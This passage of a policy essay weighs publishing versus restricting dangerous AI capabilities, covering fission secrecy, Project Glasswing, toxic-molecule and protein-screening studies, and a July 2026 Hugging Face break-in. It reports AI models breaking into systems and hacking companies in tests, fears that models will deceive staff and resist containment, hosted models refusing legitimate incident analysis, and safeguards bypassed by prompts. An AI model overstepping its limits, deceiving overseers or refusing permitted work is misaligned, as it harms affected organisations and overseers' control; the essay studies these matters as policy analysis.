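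Physicists gradually began keeping fission research secret again in 1940. Szilard held back a paper on reactor design. Columbia withheld Fermi's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a promising reactor material. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. Then in June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium, because they had not seen their work's connection with fission. The outcry helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without government involvement.

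Historians disagree about how much the silence about carbon achieved. Weart thinks it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German scientists wrongly rejected carbon and spent years short of the alternative, heavy water. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) presents evidence that makes this much less likely. Germany's best graphite contained so much boron that it absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the graphite American firms eventually made for Fermi's reactor. The German army knew about the boron by 1942 and judged that producing purer carbon was practically impossible. In 1939, Werner Heisenberg had also predicted the same absorption figure that Fermi's group measured and kept secret. Publishing that figure might have raised German hopes, but it would not have given Germany better graphite.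 Weart's point may still hold for the Soviet scientists, who also overlooked carbon at first.

The wider secrecy does seem to have kept German scientists ignorant of American progress, though they were also overconfident and had poor spies. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes questions that German intelligence sent to a supposed agent in America near the end of the war. They asked where the heavy water was being made, long after the Americans had built huge graphite reactors. But silence can also reveal a secret, as it did in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that nobody was publishing on fission any more, or citing Flerov's own work on it, and concluded that the Americans must have a nuclear programme.

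Wellerstein told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that Szilard's campaign failed but created physicists' first serious system for reviewing publications on security grounds. Its creators expected it to be temporary. Wellerstein later wrote, in a book quoted by Science for the People, that self-censorship "morphed, surprisingly quickly, into a system of government control over scientific publication". Supporters of restriction can take some encouragement from how fast Breit's committee worked, but it had advantages that AI lacks: a small field, a common enemy, and a few journals that handled nearly every important paper.

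### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Joliot's team refused to withhold their results partly because they expected others to publish. Fermi reasoned similarly after the first French paper appeared, since he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore what others might publish and ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

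Asking what the whole field should do works well when believing the excuse that others will publish anyway helps to make it true. The French believed that scientists everywhere were looking for neutrons from fission. According to Weart, only one other group, at Columbia, was doing a similar experiment, and it was prepared to wait. The two laboratories could have withheld the neutron count for a while if each had trusted the other. But the question would not necessarily have produced agreement, because Joliot might have answered that the whole field should publish.

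The reply is much less convincing once a capability is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe would also set aside the argument that a publication adds little to the existing literature, but a new rule can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The reply is also weaker when some developers are determined to publish. If nine out of ten developers will release a capability regardless, the tenth prevents nothing by holding back, and its users lose the benefits. The tenth might still hold back to help establish a norm, as Connor Leahy did with GPT-2, but two students at Brown still released their own copy later.

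Szilard's approach deals with this better because it was conditional. Joliot was asked by cable whether he would delay publication if the Americans did. Even after the first French paper, Szilard wanted Columbia to keep withholding its results. He reasoned that Joliot would have to agree, because otherwise the Americans would see French results while the French saw none of theirs. A conditional promise avoids a pointless sacrifice and gives others a reason to join. It requires everyone to see who is keeping it, but a public release of weights is easy to notice.

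Researchers who accept Shevlane and Dafoe's question still have to choose what to restrict. A rule against releasing any language model would sacrifice most of the benefits of openness, far more than a rule against releasing models with expert-level knowledge of virology. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework isn't enough to decide between these rules because it covers only security. They acknowledge that economic growth, scientific progress and civilian control of science might justify a publication that makes misuse somewhat worse.

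### What the holders do with it

Restriction leaves a dangerous capability with the companies and governments that already have it, and they might abuse it or fail to control it. This is the most serious objection to non-proliferation, and it became much more concrete in 2026.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful models. Their doubts extended to hosted access, and so went well beyond the dispute over open weights. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick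 us successfully". Mills cited more than two dozen sources who knew about the internal debates, but they were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how common these views are.

Keeping a model inside the company is a real defence against terrorism but a poor one against the model escaping. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were unreleased. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who said that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". OpenAI has said that it intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the break-in. Anthropic has said that its models were running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies. Testers have a sensible reason to switch off some safeguards, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it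 refuses to. But a test run that way needs stronger containment than a public product does, and these tests didn't have it.

Anthropic's spokesperson conceded the main point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, but these do little to reassure people worried about what happens before a release.

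A government can inspect a handful of companies but not everyone who has downloaded a model, and a company can shut down a model that only it possesses. Some of the people in Mills's report would therefore keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business.

This answer depends on someone actually carrying out the inspections. Chan told reporters that outsiders can't completely trust the companies' own accounts of their models' safety. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want to trust a single holder either, so they reject a government-led project to monopolise superintelligence. They want rival states to watch one another's projects and, if necessary, sabotage them. That might restrain a state trying to dominate its rivals, but it offers little protection to people who fear their own government or a company close to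 it. Releasing the weights would break the holders' monopoly, but it would also give the model to any future group like Aum Shinrikyo. Outside inspection, with binding rules on how companies use their unreleased models, would weaken the holders' power without giving such groups the model.

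## The case for delayed and selective release

A developer that thinks a model is dangerous has options between publishing the weights and withholding all access. It can host the model for others to use without releasing the weights, give some users access before others, or publish a finding with part of it left out. People who favour these approaches expect most dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, and they want defenders to get each one first and use the extra time.

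### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the case for restriction. She agrees that terrorists could use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe and that society is not ready, but rejects the conclusion that governments should keep such models scarce indefinitely.

Each new leading model costs more to train than the last, but the cost of matching any particular model falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Suppose the cost falls a thousandfold in five years, as in a projection Kembery cites. A model that cost $100 million would then cost $10 million to reproduce after about 20 months and $100,000 after five years, so a rich criminal group could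 afford to reproduce it long before a poor one. If somebody released the weights of a comparable model in the meantime, neither group would have to wait for the cost to fall.

Toner therefore separates "frontier targets", meaning the best systems at a given time, from "fixed-capability targets", such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. Export controls on chips can affect who builds frontier models, because the largest clusters may contain hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. Toner imagines a world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

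Governments can use the time before a capability becomes cheap, which Toner calls the "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly see that the capability is coming and ends when it is widely available. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping frontier models private for longer, and researchers can lengthen it by spotting the danger earlier, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. Toner thought that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

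Some of the work to do in that time involves AI, such as building the newest models into defensive software before attackers have equally good ones. Much of it, such as planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack or preparing factories to scale up vaccine production, doesn't. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more of this kind of work as "a crucial complement" to limits on what models can do.

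Toner's position is closer to the competing positions than the title of Toner's piece suggests. Toner thinks a lag of months or years is worth having, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect less from restriction. Toner also reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading, though they too saw non-proliferation as a way to gain time. The remaining disagreement is largely about how invasive policy should become as the capability gets cheaper.

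The buffer may still be too short. Toner worries that several threats could arrive at once, or that a new technique could make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, with little or no warning. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people, because humanity has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than itself.

### How much control each kind of release leaves

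The table lists six kinds of release, beginning with those that leave the developer the most control.

| Release | What the developer can see | What it can stop | What it can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Requests and answers | A request, an account or the whole service | Future access, but no answers already given |
| Hosted access for vetted users | Requests, answers and who is asking | An application, a request or an account | Future access, but no answers already given |
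| Defender-first window | The selected defenders' use, if the model stays hosted | The wider release, until it happens | Defenders' access, until any release of weights |
| Paper without the key detail | Who asks for the detail | Publication of the detail | Nothing in the paper |
| Weights with default safeguards | Little beyond download counts | Some casual misuse, through trained refusals | Nothing |
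| Full release | Little beyond download counts | Nothing | Nothing |

Much of the theory behind hosted access comes from Toby Shevlane, who wrote the framework on publication and security with Dafoe. In 2022 Shevlane gave the name "structured access" to arrangements in which the developer mediates every use, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* summarises it. Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, shows where the idea came from. Researchers upload a trained model so that others can check the work, just as a biologist shares a lab notebook, but other people can also put the model to use. Shevlane writes that such systems travel the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as scientific knowledge when they may be hazardous machines. An author who publishes at an AI conference can demand a citation but can't stop anyone from using the work.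 OpenAI, however, could stop people from using GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, because it ran the model on its own servers and gave researchers and developers access through an interface.

A developer's monitoring of its users can be quite intrusive. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it kept traffic records for 30 days, even for customers whose earlier contracts had promised no retention, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026). Its safeguards rerouted risky requests, on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic could also withdraw the whole model, and it suspended access to Fable 5 after a US government directive and later restored it.

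Hosted access fails when users get around the safeguards with prompts, a rival trains a model on the outputs, or someone steals the weights. The safeguards also block honest users whose work resembles an attack, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to analyse a break-in at the company. A developer can reduce the risk by providing only finished products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run the model in the background and return results such as a suggested patch. This stops customers from asking the model to write an attack, but also from using it for defensive work the developer didn't anticipate.

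Vetting deals with the refusals by lifting some safeguards for people with a legitimate need. The developer must then rely on its judgement of applicants and on their security, since a dishonest employee or a stolen password could give an attacker the less restricted model. A defender-first window carries the same risk and adds a deadline, because the selected defenders gain a lead only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the wider release.

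Leaving the key detail out of a paper works best when the detail is hard to guess and will soon stop being dangerous. Anthropic does this with software flaws. For each finding, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the report's text. Nobody can recover the report from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check that the two match. A missing method is easier to replace than a missing flaw report, as students showed when they rebuilt GPT-2 from OpenAI's description. Readers also can't fully check a result without its most important part.

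Users can remove the safeguards from a model once its weights are released. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* assumes that sophisticated attackers will do this, but that the safeguards will still deter some opportunists. Because safeguards also make the model refuse some legitimate requests, which slows down that work, a developer has to measure both effects to know whether they are worth including.

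### Project Glasswing

The largest trial of a defender-first window began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, received access at launch, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

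The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, it found a flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

A follow-up on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser. Outsiders could check few of these figures because Anthropic and its partners were withholding details until users had installed the patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert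 Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as water, power and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the company expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release.

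The general release came a week later, on 9 June, nine weeks after the project began. Anthropic resolved the apparent contradiction with broad safeguards. Fable 5 belonged to the same class of models as Mythos but blocked work that could serve both attack and defence. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told reporters that this would also turn away some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Only selected users got Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, and its successor, Mythos 5.2, is also open only to vetted organisations. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities but still doesn't have the ones that led Anthropic to restrict it.

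### What defenders did with the time

The best public record of the window covers open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. The people who maintain this software are often volunteers. The May figures below come from Anthropic's follow-up and from its dashboard, as quoted at the time by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from the dashboard as Anthropic (2026) updated it on 2 November.

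| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Finding flaws was evidently much easier than fixing them. Anthropic hires outside firms to check flaws before it reports them to maintainers. By November these firms had confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were already known, and for others Anthropic lacked the capacity to write reports. It sent maintainers another 3,225 without an independent check. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down in May.

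VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts even fewer fixes, 217, with only 15 added since early September. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and its count is probably too low. Patrick Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this count with the dashboard and found that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The 629 figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Cornelißen also points out that neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patched in their own products.

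VulnCheck's doubts about quality are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's outside firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total and counted flaws that someone had already reported. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones, while nine were awaiting a decision. Checking false reports takes time that volunteers could spend on patches.

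Companies fixing their own code seem to have used the time better. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning product for businesses, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with a weaker, publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these customers not having to wait for volunteers. This suggests that early access does the most good when the defenders who receive the model also control the software, and that much of the useful work didn't require exclusive access to Mythos.

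A patch protects only the people who install it. In one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An attacker with a similar model could attack a hospital that takes weeks to update its computers.

Flaws that defenders know about but haven't fixed are also becoming harder to keep secret. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November, and suggests that other people are finding the same flaws while reports wait. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so some of that increase may come from late entries. But Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also says that other people were rediscovering flaws more often. For serious flaws it reports from January 2027, the company will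 normally wait 30 days before publishing the details, down from 90. It also admitted that some serious flaws had passed the old deadline without being made public, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

This record is a good reason to spend more on patching, but it is a weak argument for having released Mythos without safeguards in April, because attackers would have had the same list of flaws to exploit and the volunteers would have had the same backlog. Anthropic has moved some of its support toward patching. It now tries to include a patch or workaround with each report, and in August it set up a $35 million fund of model credits for open-source security. Credits can help a maintainer write a patch, but someone still has to review it.

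### Who counts as a defender

Anthropic chose the organisations where it thought a hack could do the most damage. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That is a sensible way to ration a few places, but it favours large organisations. About 200 organisations had access by June, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

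The selection was also hard for outsiders to judge. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted that the company would not name the new members, though Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* cites a report that they included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Keeping the list private makes sense for security, since thieves could use it to find organisations with access to Mythos. But a rejected water company can't easily argue that it had a stronger case than members it can't identify. Anthropic also planned to charge participants once their free credits ran out, so it had a commercial interest in whom it admitted.

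OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, relies more on applications. The company vets both security researchers and organisations, and reserves unrestricted use of its cyber models for those it approves. The blogger George Liu, who has enrolled in the programme, writes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* that he found Anthropic's later programme similar. An application process allows smaller defenders to get access, but it also requires checking many more people, and a single bad decision could give an attacker access.

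Anthropic has since moved closer to this approach. In October it opened three tiers of access to security professionals who apply, and it moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Tools that return only patches or alerts could reach even more organizations, because the developer wouldn't have to trust a small hospital, for example, with control of the model. The hospital would still have to buy a tool.

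None of this changes who makes the decision. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, and it would have no model to sell. It would need to work quickly, though, because each week spent on an application would shorten the defenders' lead.

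## Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

People who want to publish, restrict or delay dangerous research disagree about whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. The same result can help attackers cause harm and help defenders prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe designed their 2020 framework to work out which effect is larger. They had noticed that OpenAI and its critics both borrowed arguments about GPT-2 from computer security, where publishing a weakness often makes people safer. They doubted that publishing AI research would have the same effect.

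### What decides the balance

Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. An attacker gains little from a published result that they would have discovered alone or learned from other attackers. Defenders also gain little from what they would have learned anyway, so researchers who want to publish a warning should ask whether defenders already know about the danger. A warning that reveals one of a system's many hidden weaknesses is valuable, but a warning adds nothing if there is only one way to misuse a technology and everyone can see it.

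To benefit from published research, readers must also be able to understand and apply it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment and years of experience. Attackers can learn from defensive research too, as OpenAI recognised when it published its GPT-2 detector.

Publication helps defenders only if they can turn the knowledge into protection. That depends partly on how many more people would work on a solution once they knew about the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire's comparison between software developers, who can learn a lot from outsiders who read their code, and an army, which would learn little by publishing the location of its landmines. Protection also depends on whether an effective solution exists. A superficial flaw is easier to remove than one built into the foundations of a system,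 and some attacks overwhelm any defence. Finally, the solution has to reach the people at risk. A website's owner can fix the site for every visitor at once, while faulty locks have to be replaced one by one.

The table applies the five factors to a software flaw and to a 1960s design for enriching uranium. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss most of the entries, and the others follow from their examples.

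| Factor | Flaw in common software | Uranium enrichment design |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because there is a constant supply of flaws to find | Probably not soon |
| Can attackers apply it? | Easily, if someone supplies the attack code | Only with a state's resources |
| Would more people work on a defence? | Yes, starting with the software's maker | Few could contribute |
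| Does an effective defence exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | None that protects a city |
| Is the defence cheap to spread? | Often, through automatic updates | There is nothing to spread |

This is a reasonable case for publishing software flaws, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a patch, but a very poor one for publishing enrichment designs. Although few states could have used such a design, any state that did would have gained a weapon its neighbours couldn't defend against.

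Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field, but people can easily carry one field's publishing habits into another. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use. This was normal practice in computer security, but locksmiths called it irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks building by building.

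### The Goldilocks zone

Publication makes the biggest difference to people who can use a result but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone".

Let *a* be the chance that someone could apply a published result, and *d* the chance that they would have discovered it themselves. If anyone able to discover the result could also apply it, publication raises a person's chance of having usable knowledge by *a* − *d*. In an example with invented numbers, a novice has a 5% chance of applying the result and no chance of discovering it, so publication adds 5 percentage points. A competent engineering team has chances of 80% and 10%, a gain of 70 points. A leading laboratory has chances of 99% and 90%, a gain of only 9 points.

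The zone moves with what the researchers publish:

- **An idea** that only a handful of scientists could have had extends the zone upwards. Even the leading laboratory now has almost no chance of discovering it alone, so it gains nearly 99 points.
- **Code** extends the zone downwards. Skilled engineers could have written the program from the paper, but less skilled people could not.
- **Weights** matter most to people who could run the model but couldn't afford to train it.

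A laboratory that publishes all of these at once helps nearly everyone who can use any of them. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe are not persuaded by the argument that hostile states could do the research themselves. Those states might be able to, but researchers should consider all possible wrongdoers, not only the most capable. Even an agency that could rebuild a model from a paper might never have had the paper's central idea.

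The zone contains defenders as well as attackers. A bank's security team and a criminal gang might have similar skills and budgets, and released weights might help them equally. The zone therefore shows whom a publication will empower, but judging whether people will be safer afterwards requires the other factors.

### Why AI looked worse than software

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that much AI misuse would exploit how people interact. In one early case, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that no software update can replace. Researchers could warn the public to distrust what it hears and reads, but people who took the advice would also start to distrust true information.

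Detecting AI-generated material gives only partial protection against misuse. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced the language model Grover, found that when the model's articles were filtered through a detector, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector was trained on many of them. Even a good detector may be impractical. To stop faked phone calls, for example, someone would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing power and deal with false alarms about real people.

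Defenders may also need the publication less than attackers do. A company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers, might well have discovered the same result itself, while most fraudsters would not have. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security.

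They also advised researchers to judge the line of research a paper belongs to, not just the paper itself. Some people had dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its text was hard to steer towards a chosen subject, but later models soon began to solve that problem. The advice is good, but it makes the judgement more speculative, since almost any advance in general-purpose AI could eventually contribute to something dangerous.

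The conclusion leaves out research benefits unrelated to security, so a paper can be bad for security and still be worth publishing. For example, a better translation system might help fraudsters write to victims in more languages, but few people would want to suppress it for that reason. The framework also has no common scale for its factors, so two people can agree on every answer and still disagree about the overall effect.

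Its prediction about AI is based largely on the misuses that worried people in 2020, such as fake text and voices. Three later cases involve chemistry, biology and software, where the obstacles to attack and defence differ.

### A warning about toxic molecules

In 2021 the Swiss government's Spiez Laboratory invited the American drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to discuss how people might misuse its technology. The company's researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health and had never considered the question. They took a model that normally avoids generating toxic molecules and changed it to generate them. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

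Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins reported the experiment in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022). They published the result and the general approach but showed the details only to the journal's reviewers. In later slides, Ekins recalls that Spiez approved the text before they submitted it and that the editor and reviewers then cut more. After five months, the journal released the paper by accident, before telling its authors.

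Readers therefore learned that the experiment had worked and roughly why. Someone with the right training could probably have filled in much of the rest, because the company's software resembled open-source programs. But the experiment produced only a list of molecules on a computer. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* (2024), the security scholar Margaret Kosal points out that an attacker would still need materials and considerable skill to make a chemical and handle it safely, and that this is harder for a new chemical than for a known one. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) similarly objects that the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. An attacker who could make a new one could presumably make an existing one, so publishing the experiment probably added little risk.

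It is harder to say how much publication helped defenders. They had no patch to install, so the benefit had to come from the warning. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Lentzos said the work could be a "springboard" for policy. According to Ekins's slides, the White House contacted the company within weeks, the FBI telephoned, and international bodies concerned with chemical weapons invited the researchers to speak. Ekins credits publication with increasing engagement on dual-use research, but also asks whether the work should have been published at all.

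Attention protects people only if someone acts on it, and meetings are weak evidence that anyone did. Nobody made the new molecules, so the experiment doesn't show that they were as toxic as predicted. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, says the experiment showed how easily researchers could redirect such a model. The warning needed only that finding, which is a good reason to publish the warning without the method, as Urbina and colleagues did. It is not evidence that publishing the method would have been safe.

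### Proteins that passed the screen

Microsoft's study of DNA screening had a much clearer benefit for defenders. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's sequence resembles a known toxin or part of a dangerous pathogen. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and the protein engineer Bruce Wittmann used AI to design thousands of altered versions of the poison ricin. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they then asked two DNA companies to test their screening software on the designs, and it missed virtually all of them.

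According to the student newspaper The Tech (2025), the US National Security Council's biosecurity lead brought the researchers' paper to a workshop that October and suggested that they should probably not distribute it. The researchers kept the problem confidential while they worked on a fix, as is the practice for newly discovered software flaws. Jacob Beal, whose company makes screening software, helped set the rule that the project could admit anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. This applies counterfactual possession to individuals, since secrecy would have done little to limit what such people could do.

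The team spent ten months testing the screening tools and developing patches, and four developers of screening software took part. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the work covered about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. Before the patches, one tool caught only about 23% of the altered versions, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. Afterwards, the average detection rate was 72%.

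The updated tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work, which is the more important figure. Missing the other designs matters less because many of them would probably have produced useless proteins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in Science in October 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

Under the 2020 framework, the Microsoft study's finding looks more like a software flaw than a dangerous biological discovery, because an effective fix existed and a few developers could send it to many DNA companies. Shevlane and Dafoe used viruses that are hard to vaccinate against as an example of research where publication does little for defence. That example is still fair, but the Microsoft study shows that where a fix is applied can matter more than the scientific field.

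The study also shows that defenders can benefit from disclosure without publication. Telling a few companies privately led to the patches, and most of the protection was in place before the paper appeared. Publication did let other scientists examine the work, and it let DNA customers and governments know that old screening software was no longer good enough. But anyone who cites the study as proof that openness helps defenders should say whether they mean private disclosure or publication.

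Even after the fix, the researchers did not publish everything. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that they sorted the data and code into tiers by level of danger. Scientists who want the restricted tiers apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and state who they are and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. IBBIS can release material more widely when the danger subsides, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to keep the system running. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed such an arrangement.

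The reviewers had difficulty agreeing on what to withhold, according to James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, who spoke at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). Their opinions varied with their tolerance for risk, and the most cautious tended to have outsized influence because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. A framework from software security was a helpful start but did not capture all the biological risks. The reviewers also couldn't settle their disagreements by experiment, since nobody was going to make the proteins and test whether they were good weapons.

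The severity of the flaw is uncertain because the original study took place entirely on computers. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites later laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggested that the design tools tested may not be good enough to produce proteins that both work and get past updated screening. The paper also reports harder tests of the patched screening software. Two of the four screening tools did well without further changes, and newer versions of the others improved.

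The researchers expect this protection to weaken because the software looks for resemblance to known dangers, so it would fail if AI could design working proteins that resembled nothing in nature. Tools that predict what a sequence does might solve the problem, but none was ready for use. Some DNA companies don't screen orders at all, as eWeek notes, so better tools wouldn't catch dangerous orders placed with them. The researchers again restricted their supplementary data, even though the results were mostly reassuring.

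### The attack that hosted models would not analyse

A defender used an open-weight model during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to separate serious warnings from routine noise, raised the alarm. Most of the attacker's actions had failed, and the staff needed to work out which passwords and access keys it had reached and to tell real damage from decoys.

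Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains why the hosted models were of little use. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the developers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini later reported that these hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff used GLM-5.2 to finish the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company.

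This is an example of the Goldilocks zone favouring a defender. Hugging Face had the staff and hardware to run a capable model but could hardly have trained one during an attack, so it depended on someone else having published the weights. Smaller companies may not be able to do the same. In a comment on the disclosure, one reader asked whether a victim without expensive servers would be helpless, and another replied that four compact AI computers would be enough. Even if that is right, the victim would need people who could set them up.

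The case is much less informative about attackers. When Hugging Face wrote its account, it did not know which model was behind the attack, and noted that an attacker using an open-weight model would face no usage policy. The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. So the incident is not evidence of how often criminals use open weights, and one useful defence can't show that open weights do more good than harm. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models because its business is hosting them. But it was careful in its conclusion, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

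The attack also did not begin with deliberate misuse, which is what the 2020 framework mainly covers. In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending the framework to people who use a technology carelessly. The best remedy may then be to fix the technology or hold it back until it is safer. Better containment at OpenAI would have prevented this attack, regardless of what anyone else had published.

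The incident also doesn't show that defenders need open access to the most dangerous models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes several security tasks that people often treat as one. A model that can find software flaws can't necessarily break into a network, reconstruct an attack or get a patch installed. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs, and a company preparing for an attack could test whether a less capable model would be too. If so, a rule that blocked the release of only the strongest attack models would hardly hinder incident investigators. Vetting investigators in advance would also help, though those who can't rely on being approved would be safer following Hugging Face's advice to keep a tested model on their own machines.

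### Whether AI-made patches change the answer

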